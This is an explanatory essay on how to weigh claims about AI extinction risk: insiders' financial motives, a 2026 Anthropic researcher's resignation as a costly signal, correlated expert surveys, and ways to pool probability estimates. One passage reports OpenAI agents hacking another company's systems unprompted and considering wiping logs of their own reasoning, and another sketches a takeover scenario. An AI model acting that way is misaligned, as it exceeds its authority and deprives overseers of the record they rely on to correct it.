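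Sacks has interests of his own. He says that he and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, have sold most of their stakes in AI. But in July 2025 Craft invested $22 million in Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors, and Vultron mentioned in its announcement that a White House adviser had co-founded Craft. These interests are a reason to be careful with his description of other people's motives, but not with his argument about fixed costs, which anyone can check.

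| Sum | What it is | Which message it favours |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion, period not given | Moskovitz's spending on AI safety advocacy, according to Townhall | Alarm |
| $1 billion over five years | Anthropic's payments to the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation, according to The American Conservative | Alarm, since evaluators gain from rules that require them |
| $910,000 in one quarter of 2025 | Anthropic's lobbying, according to tportal | Disputed |
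| More than $100 million by October 2025 | Technology companies' money for super PACs, according to tportal | Reassurance |
| $22 million | Craft Ventures' investment in Vultron, according to tportal | Reassurance |
| $81 billion | Anthropic's share sale, according to WPXI | Disputed |

The two sides of this table can't be meaningfully added up, because a grant, an election donation and a share sale buy different things. More of the documented political spending supports reassurance than alarm. The philanthropic total may be larger than the super PAC figure, but it probably covers many years and comes from a column written to attack the donors. Both are tiny next to the share sale, so it matters a lot whether fear raises or lowers the price of AI shares, but unfortunately nobody can tell which it does.

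Researchers can have an interest in reassurance without owning shares in AI companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most AI researchers want advanced models to be open source, so that anyone can download and modify them. Strict safety rules might forbid this for the most capable models, and many university researchers would then have to ask a company for access. A scientist who has spent twenty years on a technology also has some reason not to want the public to see it as a threat to humanity. No one has measured how strongly either interest affects what researchers say.

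### Testing the motives against surveys

The surveys give no sign that commercial interest makes people exaggerate the danger. If it did, company researchers should be more alarmed than university researchers, whose salaries don't depend on selling AI. AI Impacts found the same median answer for both groups, and the UCL team found company researchers more likely to say that the public worries too much.

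So if employers influence their researchers' opinions at all, they seem to push them towards reassurance, but the effect cannot be large. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission from authors and artists to train models on their work, which would obviously cost the companies money. Of the researchers in industry, 43% said yes, compared with 47% of those at universities, a gap small enough to be chance. Company researchers kept noticeably quiet only about environmental damage. Almost none named it as their main worry, but only 2% of university researchers did either.

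Selection could also produce this pattern, because people who are relaxed about AI may be more willing to join a company. If an employer's hires start out calmer than average, working there could even make them more alarmed without the surveys showing it. The UCL results also don't give separate figures for industry and university researchers who named existential risk, which would allow the most direct comparison.

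The test is weakest for executives, whom the marketing theory is mostly about. Ten chief executives who all answered 50% would hardly change the median in a survey of several hundred company researchers. Executives also own far more of their companies than most employees do and are responsible for raising money. The surveys reached few people at the leading companies, long before Anthropic sold its shares to the public.

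The surveys also measure what researchers believe, whereas marketing depends on what people say in public. A researcher who exaggerated on stage to please an employer could still answer a questionnaire honestly, because an anonymous estimate of 10% doesn't help sell a chatbot. The surveys can therefore show that working in industry doesn't make researchers privately more afraid, but they cannot rule out deliberate exaggeration by a few public figures.

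For executives, it is more useful to compare what the same person says at different times. In a 2016 profile that Smith quotes, Altman said he was preparing for disasters, including an attack by AI, and had guns, gold and gas masks ready. He later put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and more recently called it "big enough to take seriously". Altman has sounded less alarmed as his company has become more valuable, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. This is only one case, and he may have changed his mind for good reasons. Amodei says he has worked on AI's risks since 2016, years before Anthropic existed. His share in the company can't have caused his original concern, although it may affect which remedies he now favors.

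### Which speakers each motive reaches

The commercial motive applies to executives, investors and, to a lesser extent, employees who own shares, because their wealth depends on an AI company. It can distort their claims in either direction, so a listener should be careful both when they describe their models' power and when they promise to control them. The wish to shut out competitors applies to an even smaller group, the owners and managers of the few leading companies. Neither motive gives a university researcher without shares or consulting contracts a reason to exaggerate.

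Most retired researchers also have little to gain from alarm. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Prospect reports that when the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him in September 2026 about Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, he called it "not unreasonable". Hinton has no AI product to sell and no rivals to exclude. Someone in his position might still hold shares in a former employer, but those would be a reason to keep quiet.

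Grants could motivate the staff of safety organisations and academics who depend on the same few donors. They give little motive to Amodei, whose company raised in a single share sale eighty times what Moskovitz has reportedly spent. Freedom from regulation matters to Sacks, the donors behind the super PACs and companies that release open models. It matters much less to critics such as the linguist Emily Bender, who dismisses talk of extinction but also attacks the industry.

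Everyone who argues about AI in public, including Hinton, Bender and Marx, may gain attention by doing so. The thousands of researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys can't gain attention from their answers, because the published data do not include their names. None of the motives in this dispute gives them much reason to estimate the risk at 10% instead of 1%.

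## Warnings that cost the speaker something

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less valuable as evidence, but a speaker who gives up money to issue the warning can restore some of that value. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that an insincere person would be unlikely to make because of what they would lose. Even a large sacrifice is not enough unless a sincere person would accept it and an insincere person would not.

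The economist Michael Spence showed how this works in a 1973 model of hiring. Suppose employers cannot tell able applicants from the rest, but would pay an able one $100,000 more over a career. A degree costs an able student $60,000 in fees and effort. A weaker student has to repeat courses, so the same degree costs $140,000. The able student ends up $40,000 better off with a degree and the weaker one $40,000 worse off, so only able people get degrees. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the courses are useless. If easier courses cut the weaker student's cost to $80,000, everyone would get a degree and employers could learn nothing from it.

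### The resignation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the claim that caused most of the uproar, that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

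Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, a leader of its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He wrote that present models pose a low risk, but that he fears what may come once AI improves itself. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

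Coxon gave a date but no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a period that runs about six years longer.

The timing made people suspicious because Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale in June and reportedly hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing. The computer scientist Cal Newport accused the companies of bragging about the harm they could do, and mentioned that Gary Marcus had called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products. Among the heads of large companies, Dario Amodei agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according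 to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

### Whether Coxon means it

According to Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic with no shares, because he had been there for four months and employees' first shares vest, or become theirs to keep, after six. On the schedule reported at the time, Anthropic would already have been publicly traded when his shares vested. Fortune (2026) counted his leaving without shares in his favor, because nobody could now accuse him of hoping to make millions from the company's stock.

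That answers the simplest version of the marketing charge, but Alex Kantrowitz's point that speaking out can bring attention, book deals and jobs still applies. Coxon told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, that he hopes to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. It is unclear whether such rewards would have tempted someone who wasn't worried.

In a hypothetical case with made-up figures, a cynical researcher who does not fear AI is two months away from receiving shares worth $300,000. A warning that goes viral would bring in $2 million, but only one in twenty does, so a warning is worth $100,000 on average, much less than the shares. The researcher also has no reason to choose between them, because they could post the same warning two months later, after receiving the shares.

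Someone who believes their own warning has a reason to leave quickly. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article based on a Wall Street Journal story, quotes Coxon as saying that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. For someone who believes that, two months is an eighth of the time left. They may also care less about money if they expect to have only a few years to spend it. Leaving early was therefore a smaller sacrifice for a frightened researcher than for a cynical one, as Spence's model requires.

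Coxon's posts eventually drew more than 170 million views, so the trade-off looks much better in hindsight than it did in advance. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, recalls that similar warnings had gone mostly unnoticed for years. He thinks nobody, including Coxon, knew this one would spread so far.

But Lambert notes that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Coxon says he decided by himself to leave, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises a Pirate Wires report that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had tried to book him for an interview on September 9. If professional help raised the chance of going viral from one in twenty to one in four, the cynic's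 post would be worth $500,000, more than the shares. Waiting would still have been better, unless the cynic thought public interest was about to fade.

A sincere person would also plan for publicity, since someone who fears for everybody's life wants to be heard. More awkwardly for Coxon, Pirate Wires reports that he answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to questions. If the report is right, he gave a misleading answer about something he knew firsthand, which is a reason to be more careful with claims that rest only on his word.

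The forfeited shares have two other weaknesses as a signal. First, Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, which is preparing its own share sale. He could still gain if fear raises the value of AI companies, but if it lowers their value, he would lose money on that equity as well as the Anthropic shares. He accused OpenAI of recklessness, however, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company. Second, he lost the Anthropic shares because he left, not because he spoke out. Someone who quit after four months over a dull job or a bad manager would have lost as much. Giving up the shares is therefore good evidence that he badly wanted to leave, but somewhat weaker evidence of his reasons.

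Some of the best evidence of Coxon's sincerity comes from people who disagree with him and had nothing obvious to gain by conceding it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accuses Coxon's supporters of manipulating the media but grants that his fear "seems heartfelt". Lambert, who thinks extinction extremely unlikely, also believes Coxon acted in good faith.

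### Whether his colleagues believe it

An honest person can still misjudge what colleagues think, especially after talking mostly to those who agree. The shares are therefore weak evidence for Coxon's description of opinion inside the companies, and a listener needs other witnesses.

Hubinger and Marks, who both work at Anthropic, confirmed the gist of what Coxon said. But they chose to post, and a company of Anthropic's size would probably produce two such replies whether a tenth or nine-tenths of its staff agreed with Coxon. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading companies holds similar views, but he isn't sure it is a majority. Nolan mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow down automated AI development, though people can want such tools without expecting anyone to die.

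Someone can also believe that AI "could" kill everyone while thinking it unlikely. The belief fits any estimate from 1% to 50%, including the 5% given by the median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Coxon is probably right that many of his colleagues believe it, but because it covers such a wide range of estimates, his report adds little to what the surveys had already found.

Coxon made a more informative claim that is harder to check. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. Only insiders can know this, so here listeners do depend on his honesty. Marks's remark about senior employees suggests the same. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies could test both claims. Even if Marks is right, experience inside the company may not be what makes people afraid. Anthropic's founders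 left OpenAI to build a more careful company, so Anthropic's longest-serving employees may have been the most worried from the start.

The most credible sentence in Hubinger's post may be the one about the missing plan. An employee who wanted to raise the share price might boast about the technology's power, but would be unlikely to add, weeks before the expected sale, that the company doesn't know how to control what it is trying to build. It is unclear how much Hubinger risked by writing this. His chief executive largely agreed with Coxon, so Anthropic probably tolerates such remarks better than most companies would.

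Critics ask why Hubinger and Marks stay if they believe what they say. In an NPR interview in WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon compared the companies to people who take up the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings* because a rival would otherwise carry it. Someone who accepts that argument can be terrified and still stay. An employee who only wants the salary would stay too, so staying doesn't show whether someone believes their own warnings.

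Marcus believed Coxon about the thinking inside the two companies, which Coxon was in a position to know and which Marcus called "self-indulgent and dangerous." He did not believe Coxon about what AI will do soon. Talking Points Memo takes the probabilities even less seriously. Its writer describes current and former employees introducing themselves, in effect, as under-10%, over-10% or 50-plus people, and asks where the numbers come from. If employees give these numbers partly to show that they belong to a small community, then even an accurate report of what the staff believe would contain far fewer independent opinions than there are employees.

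### From sincerity to accuracy

A sacrifice can be strong evidence that someone believes a warning, but it is weak evidence that the warning is true. Followers of a doomsday cult sometimes sell their houses before the appointed date, and they are sincere but wrong. Spence's model explains the difference. In the model, a degree reveals ability because more able people find it easier to earn one. Similarly, people who fear AI find it easier to resign from an AI company, whether or not their fear is justified, so a resignation can show that they are afraid but not that AI is dangerous.

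A sincere warning still deserves more weight than a sales pitch. In the dam example, an engineer who turned down the repair contract would deserve about as much belief as one who never had a financial motive, and perhaps slightly more, since people tend to check their work when a mistake would be expensive. But the value of the warning would still depend on how well the engineer can tell a dangerous dam from a sound one.

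Coxon's evidence therefore matters more than what he gave up. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, was dismayed that so few journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger asked where their claims came from. Journalists seemed to assume that the people who make the technology must know best.

In the NPR interview, Coxon said that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable and that there is no known way to control them safely. His main example was the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company's systems without being told to and considered wiping the logs of their own reasoning. OpenAI had already disclosed the hack. Coxon says he is not a whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private.

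Listeners can therefore examine much of Coxon's evidence without deciding whether to trust him. The hack is a good reason to think that AI agents sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for. Coxon gets from there to human extinction by asking people to imagine a much more intelligent system that could break into any device, do biology far beyond today's science and control every robot at once. That someone will build such a system by 2030 and that it would turn on people are both forecasts. His experience with pretraining is more relevant to the first forecast than to the second.

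People inside the companies do have one advantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they use new models weeks before the public does and see early data on later models months in advance. They may well know what AI will be able to do next spring, but a head start of a few months helps much less with forecasts about the end of the decade.

Goertzel doubts that Coxon learned his fear at work. He reports that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021, before he had worked on any leading model. Newspeak House is a London college for people who want to change how politics is done, and it has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. The Hindustan Times profile also places Coxon in London's "rationalist" community as a young adult, but adds that he was not a major figure among AI safety advocates and that friends had not thought him especially likely to quit for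 ethical reasons. If he was afraid before he joined the companies, his sincerity is more plausible, because he held the belief before it could bring him fame. But his three years there would be weaker evidence, because he may have already reached his conclusion when he arrived.

Lambert disagrees, though he grants that many insiders bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right about its abilities. He thinks they overestimate how much AI will speed up its own development, because people and organisations will remain bottlenecks. He also thinks that working among colleagues with a "religious energy" distorts their judgement. He considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously. One of his readers replied that the hack had already shown a substantial loss of control with today's systems. Lambert also has a stake, because he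 supports open models, which a frightened government might restrict. All three seem to mean what they say, but at least one must be badly wrong about the danger, so their honesty does little to settle who is right.

Coxon's remark about the end of 2027 is more useful for judging his accuracy than the shares are. He hedged with the word "could", but in January 2028 anyone will be able to compare the state of AI with what he feared.

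### Two earlier departures

A lost salary can't have mattered much to Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google in 2023, because he was 75 and had sold a company to Google ten years before. He took a greater risk with his reputation by telling the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. Few scientists would say that for effect. His reputation survived, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Axios reports that he puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

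Hinton also shows that an eminent and disinterested person can make poor forecasts. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals continued to need radiologists.

Daniel Kokotajlo sent a clearer signal than either Hinton or Coxon. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, even though he stood to lose shares he had already earned, which were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. Someone who had merely tired of the job would have signed and kept the money, so his refusal is evidence that he wanted to speak freely.

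He lost nothing in the end, because after journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and promised not to take back vested shares. He could not have counted on this when he refused, so it doesn't weaken the signal. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, and his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out on the day Coxon resigned. Kantrowitz is right that such a career can bring rewards, but in 2024 they would have been a poor reason to risk $1.7 million.

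Kokotajlo's sacrifice was no help in predicting which parts of *AI 2027* would come true. Listeners had to wait for the results.

### Paying to reassure

Calling the risk overstated can also be a sign of sincerity, if the speaker loses income or standing by saying so. One example would be a safety researcher who returned a grant after deciding that the danger was small. Another would be an Anthropic employee who publicly told Hubinger that 10% was absurd, if the mood inside the company resembles what Marks and Lambert describe. Huang's criticism of Coxon doesn't qualify, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI down.

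The founders of Mechanize are a partial example. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a group that depended heavily on donors who worry about AI, to start a company that aims to automate all work. They have since argued publicly against predictions of doom. Many people in the AI safety community were angry, and the three gave up valuable goodwill. But they also now had a company that would suffer if the public came to fear automation. An outsider cannot tell whether they lost more than they stood to gain, so their reassurance is weaker evidence than a returned grant would be.

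The public is also less likely to hear about people who make sacrifices in support of reassurance. Journalists are more likely to cover a researcher who quits because everyone may die than one who quits because the danger seems exaggerated, who may simply take another job. Suppose ten people a year quit for each reason, both groups give up as much, and journalists cover half of the first group and a tenth of the second. Readers would hear of five sacrifices in support of alarm and one in support of reassurance, although the two groups were the same size.

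## Combining the opinions of experts who disagree

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026. How much evidence these numbers provide depends on whether the people within each group would have made different mistakes.

### What another agreeing expert adds

A follower who would agree with a guru whether the guru was right or wrong adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Goldman thinks milder versions of this are common, because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third expert even if neither copied the other. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on a few opinion leaders.

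In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the reply with an example about weather forecasts. People who repeat whatever a certain meteorologist predicts may know nothing about weather, but they may have chosen her for her good record. If so, they are good judges of meteorologists, and their agreement gives a newcomer reason to trust her.

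Coady is right, but such followers can add only a limited amount of evidence. Suppose a competent meteorologist predicts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, while an incompetent one predicts rain half the time regardless. A listener who thinks a meteorologist is equally likely to be competent or incompetent should give a forecast of rain a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. Followers who have studied the record can raise that to 4 by convincing the listener that the meteorologist is competent, but more followers cannot raise it beyond that. A second competent meteorologist who worked separately and also predicted rain would raise it to 16. Similarly, a junior researcher who adopts a famous scientist's p(doom) after checking the scientist's record provides evidence that the scientist is reliable, but does not add a separate assessment of the danger.

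The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects the principle that a completely dependent opinion never counts. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument using a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked Beth's working first, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement is worth something. If he copied blindly, Lackey says we can ignore him because he formed his belief irrationally, so we need no special rule about dependence.

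Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An onlooker should think the two equally likely, because the millions all used the same method. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from those we had already heard. This also explains why Chad's answer counts if he checked Beth's working, since he might have found a mistake.

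AI research is more like the chicken example than the guru example. Few AI researchers follow anyone blindly, but many have read the same papers, used the same models and learned the same ways of thinking about them. They can therefore share an error even if they have never discussed p(doom).

### The effective number of experts

In a simple statistical model, each expert's error has two parts, one that all the experts share and one that is the expert's own. Averaging many answers tends to cancel the individual errors, because some are too high and others too low, but the shared error remains however many experts we ask.

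Let *r* be the average correlation between the experts' errors. At *r* = 0, one expert's error tells us nothing about another's, and at *r* = 1 they all make the same error. If a single expert's average squared error is 1, the average of *n* equally good experts has a squared error of

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

Independent experts would have an error of 1 / *n*, so we can ask how many of them would do as well as the correlated group. The answer is the effective number of independent opinions:

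*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same expression for experts who give probabilities, and points out that it can never exceed 1 / *r*. For the 2,778 researchers in the AI Impacts survey, a correlation of 0.2 gives

2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.2) ≈ 5

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 2,778 experts |
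|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, because nobody can measure the correlation for forecasts of extinction without knowing the right answer. Nobody can infer it from the spread of the answers either. If every researcher's estimate were ten times too high, the survey would still show disagreement between people who answered 1% and people who answered 25%. The best hint comes from questions that events have settled. In the 2022 tournament, both specialists and superforecasters gave low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve, which suggests that shared errors in this subject are large.

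A big survey is still useful for finding out what AI researchers think. Every respondent counts in full when the survey is used, as Grace uses it, to refute the claim that nobody in the field is worried, and a large sample also allows comparisons between groups such as industry and university researchers. But as evidence about AI itself, the survey may be about as informative as the opinions of five researchers who had worked independently, and adding another 2,778 researchers from the same field would leave that number at about five.

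People with different training would add more. *Value of Independence between Experts*, a 2024 paper, argues for groups that cover a wide range of relevant skills and knowledge. Suppose the errors of 100 biologists had the same correlation of 0.2 with each other but were unrelated to the AI researchers' errors. Adding the biologists would raise the effective number from 5 to almost 10. The gain would be smaller in practice, because biologists and AI researchers read some of the same news, but it is still a good reason to pay attention to small samples from other fields, such as the nuclear and biological experts in the tournament.

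Letting experts see one another's answers can make their combined answer less accurate. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people's predictions became more alike once they could see other people's, and notes that the crowd's performance can then decline. An AI researcher who has spent years hearing colleagues mention their p(doom) is in a similar position.

### What an open letter shows

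In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%, since even a 1% chance of extinction would be an enormous risk.

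*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warned that AI's abilities might outrun people's ability to understand or control it, but did not mention extinction. Zvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this wording was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk or a slowdown now.

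The signers' comments show how much they disagree. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would have preferred the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

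The number of signatures also says little about how many employees agreed. Zvi reproduces a count from the evening the letter came out, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

If 80% of the staff agreed with the letter and one in twenty of those signed, 4% of the staff would have signed. The share would be the same if only 8% agreed and half of them signed. A survey at least gives people a way to disagree, whereas someone who doesn't sign a letter may have objected to it or missed it.

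The signatures are also unlikely to be independent. Later signers could see who had already signed, and the list included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing. The letter is good evidence that many insiders, some very senior, want the ability to slow AI down. But a thousand signatures add little evidence about the chance of extinction beyond what we would learn from a few signers who had studied the question separately and explained their reasons.

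### Three ways to pool the same estimates

Anyone who wants one number from several experts has to choose how to combine their estimates. The example below uses five group estimates from earlier surveys: 0.4% from superforecasters, 2% from nuclear and biological experts, 3% from the tournament's AI experts, 5% from AI researchers and 25% from leaders in existential-risk work. These groups answered somewhat different questions, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

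The median is the middle estimate, 3%. The mean is the sum divided by five, or 7.1%. The third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25% becomes 1 to 3. The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root of their product, which converts back to a probability of 3.3%.

| Estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
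| 0.4%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 25% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| The same, but the highest is 50% | 3.0% | 12.1% | 4.0% |
| The same, but the lowest is 0.004% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% |

One very worried expert can raise the mean a lot, while one very relaxed expert hardly affects it. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to tiny estimates, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, so the median is the safest choice if some people exaggerate or answer carelessly. But an expert with an excellent reason for an extreme answer also has little effect on it.

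The arithmetic mean makes sense for a listener who believes that one of the five estimates is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are rough attempts at the same number, each too high or too low by some factor. Nobody knows which description fits AI risk better.

All three methods can mislead when experts have separate evidence, because the experts' opinions then reinforce each other. In Kahn's example, an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two slightly overconfident experts put it at 70% and 80%. The combined forecast should be 76% if their errors are almost perfectly correlated, but 88%, higher than either expert's forecast, if the errors are independent.

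The effect can be large when the probabilities are small. Suppose two experts both began at 0.1%, and each found evidence that raised the estimate to 2%, a likelihood ratio of about 20. If they found the same evidence, a listener should settle on 2%. If their evidence was independent, the listener should multiply the two ratios, which raises the estimate from 0.1% to about 29%. Weatherson (2021) argues more generally in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that the right way to combine two experts' opinions depends on how their evidence is related. AI experts probably share most of their evidence, so a compromise between their estimates is more reasonable than a figure above them all.

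More elaborate methods give extra weight to better forecasters, but there is no record of correct extinction forecasts to base the weights on. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that simple methods have held up well when data are scarce. One explanation it gives is that people introduce error when they estimate experts' skill and correlation from so little data.

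### Whether to adopt the pooled view

A layperson could adopt the pooled estimate and set aside their own impression of the arguments, an attitude philosophers call epistemic modesty. The argument for it is that the layperson's impression is just one more opinion, and probably a less informed one. If a layperson who finds the case for doom convincing added their own estimate of 60% to the five above, the least qualified person in the group would more than double the mean, from 7.1% to 15.9%.

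But a modest listener still has to decide whose opinions to pool, and that choice affects the result more than the method does. The three methods gave answers between 3% and 7.1%, while the groups ranged from 0.4% to 25%. Counting every person equally would let AI researchers outweigh the others just because AI Impacts wrote to so many of them. Giving each group similar weight is better, since people within a group are more likely to share errors, but the listener must still judge which groups to include.

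The alternative is to think through the arguments oneself, which risks what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called epistemic trespassing, or judging questions outside one's expertise. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace and later made unfounded claims about vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. If Pauling could go so wrong in medicine, a layperson who has read a little about machine learning has good reason to be careful when judging it. Levy argues that novices do something similar even when they judge only the experts' reliability.

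Ballantyne also discusses questions that span several fields, which nobody can answer without leaving their own. AI risk is one of these, so a listener who defers to an expert doesn't avoid trespassing, because the expert is trespassing too. Some checks also need no technical knowledge. For example, the wording of the question put to the existential-risk leaders shows that their 25% covers every cause, including nuclear war. Removing that figure from the five estimates lowers the mean from 7.1% to 2.6%, but the median only from 3% to 2.5%. A layperson can reasonably adjust a pooled estimate for a reason like that. Moving from 3% to 60% because an argument about superintelligence seems unanswerable is much riskier, since a specialist might see a flaw in it at once.

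### The case against using a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested theory, but there are no events similar to extinction from AI to count and no such theory of advanced AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for governments to treat one person's judgement as a measurement. Alex Kantrowitz similarly calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" in Big Technology and says that percentages make guesswork look mathematical.

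Good scores on ordinary questions cannot fully resolve this, because they are little evidence of how well someone judges rare events. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. But even if 1% were correct, there would be a 37% chance that none happened, so the clean record is only weak evidence against estimates that were ten thousand times too high.

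The usual reply, which Grace also makes for AI Impacts, is that every policy assumes some estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. A minister who refuses to pay for safety tests because nobody can quantify the risk makes the same decision as one who thinks the risk is too small to justify the cost.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify relying on the exact numbers. A decision only requires knowing whether the risk is above or below some level, and a rough judgement may be enough for that. Grace herself says that the survey's estimates are often a reason for urgent further analysis more than for acting on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. The two sides therefore disagree less about what governments should do first than about whether to use a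 percentage to argue for it.

### When different estimates support the same action

Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on four things: the probability of the catastrophe, the loss it would cause, the share of the risk that the precaution removes and the price of the precaution. It is worth paying for if

probability × share of risk removed × loss > cost

Suppose the loss is $1,000 trillion, roughly eight years of the world's economic output. Suppose also that outside testing of new models costs $0.1 trillion and removes a twentieth of the risk, while a long worldwide halt to AI development costs $20 trillion in lost growth and removes half the risk.

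| Precaution | Cost | Benefit expected by someone at 1% | Benefit expected by someone at 20% | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | $0.1 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| Long halt | $20 trillion | $5 trillion | $100 trillion | 4% |

Someone who puts p(doom) at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the tests, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement unless somebody proposes the halt. Even a typical superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, at about 0.4%, should support the tests. The halt has a break-even probability of 4%, so the person at 20% should support it and the person at 1% should oppose it. That 4% also lies between the pooled estimates in the earlier example, so a listener who used the median or the geometric mean would oppose the halt, and one who used the mean would support it.

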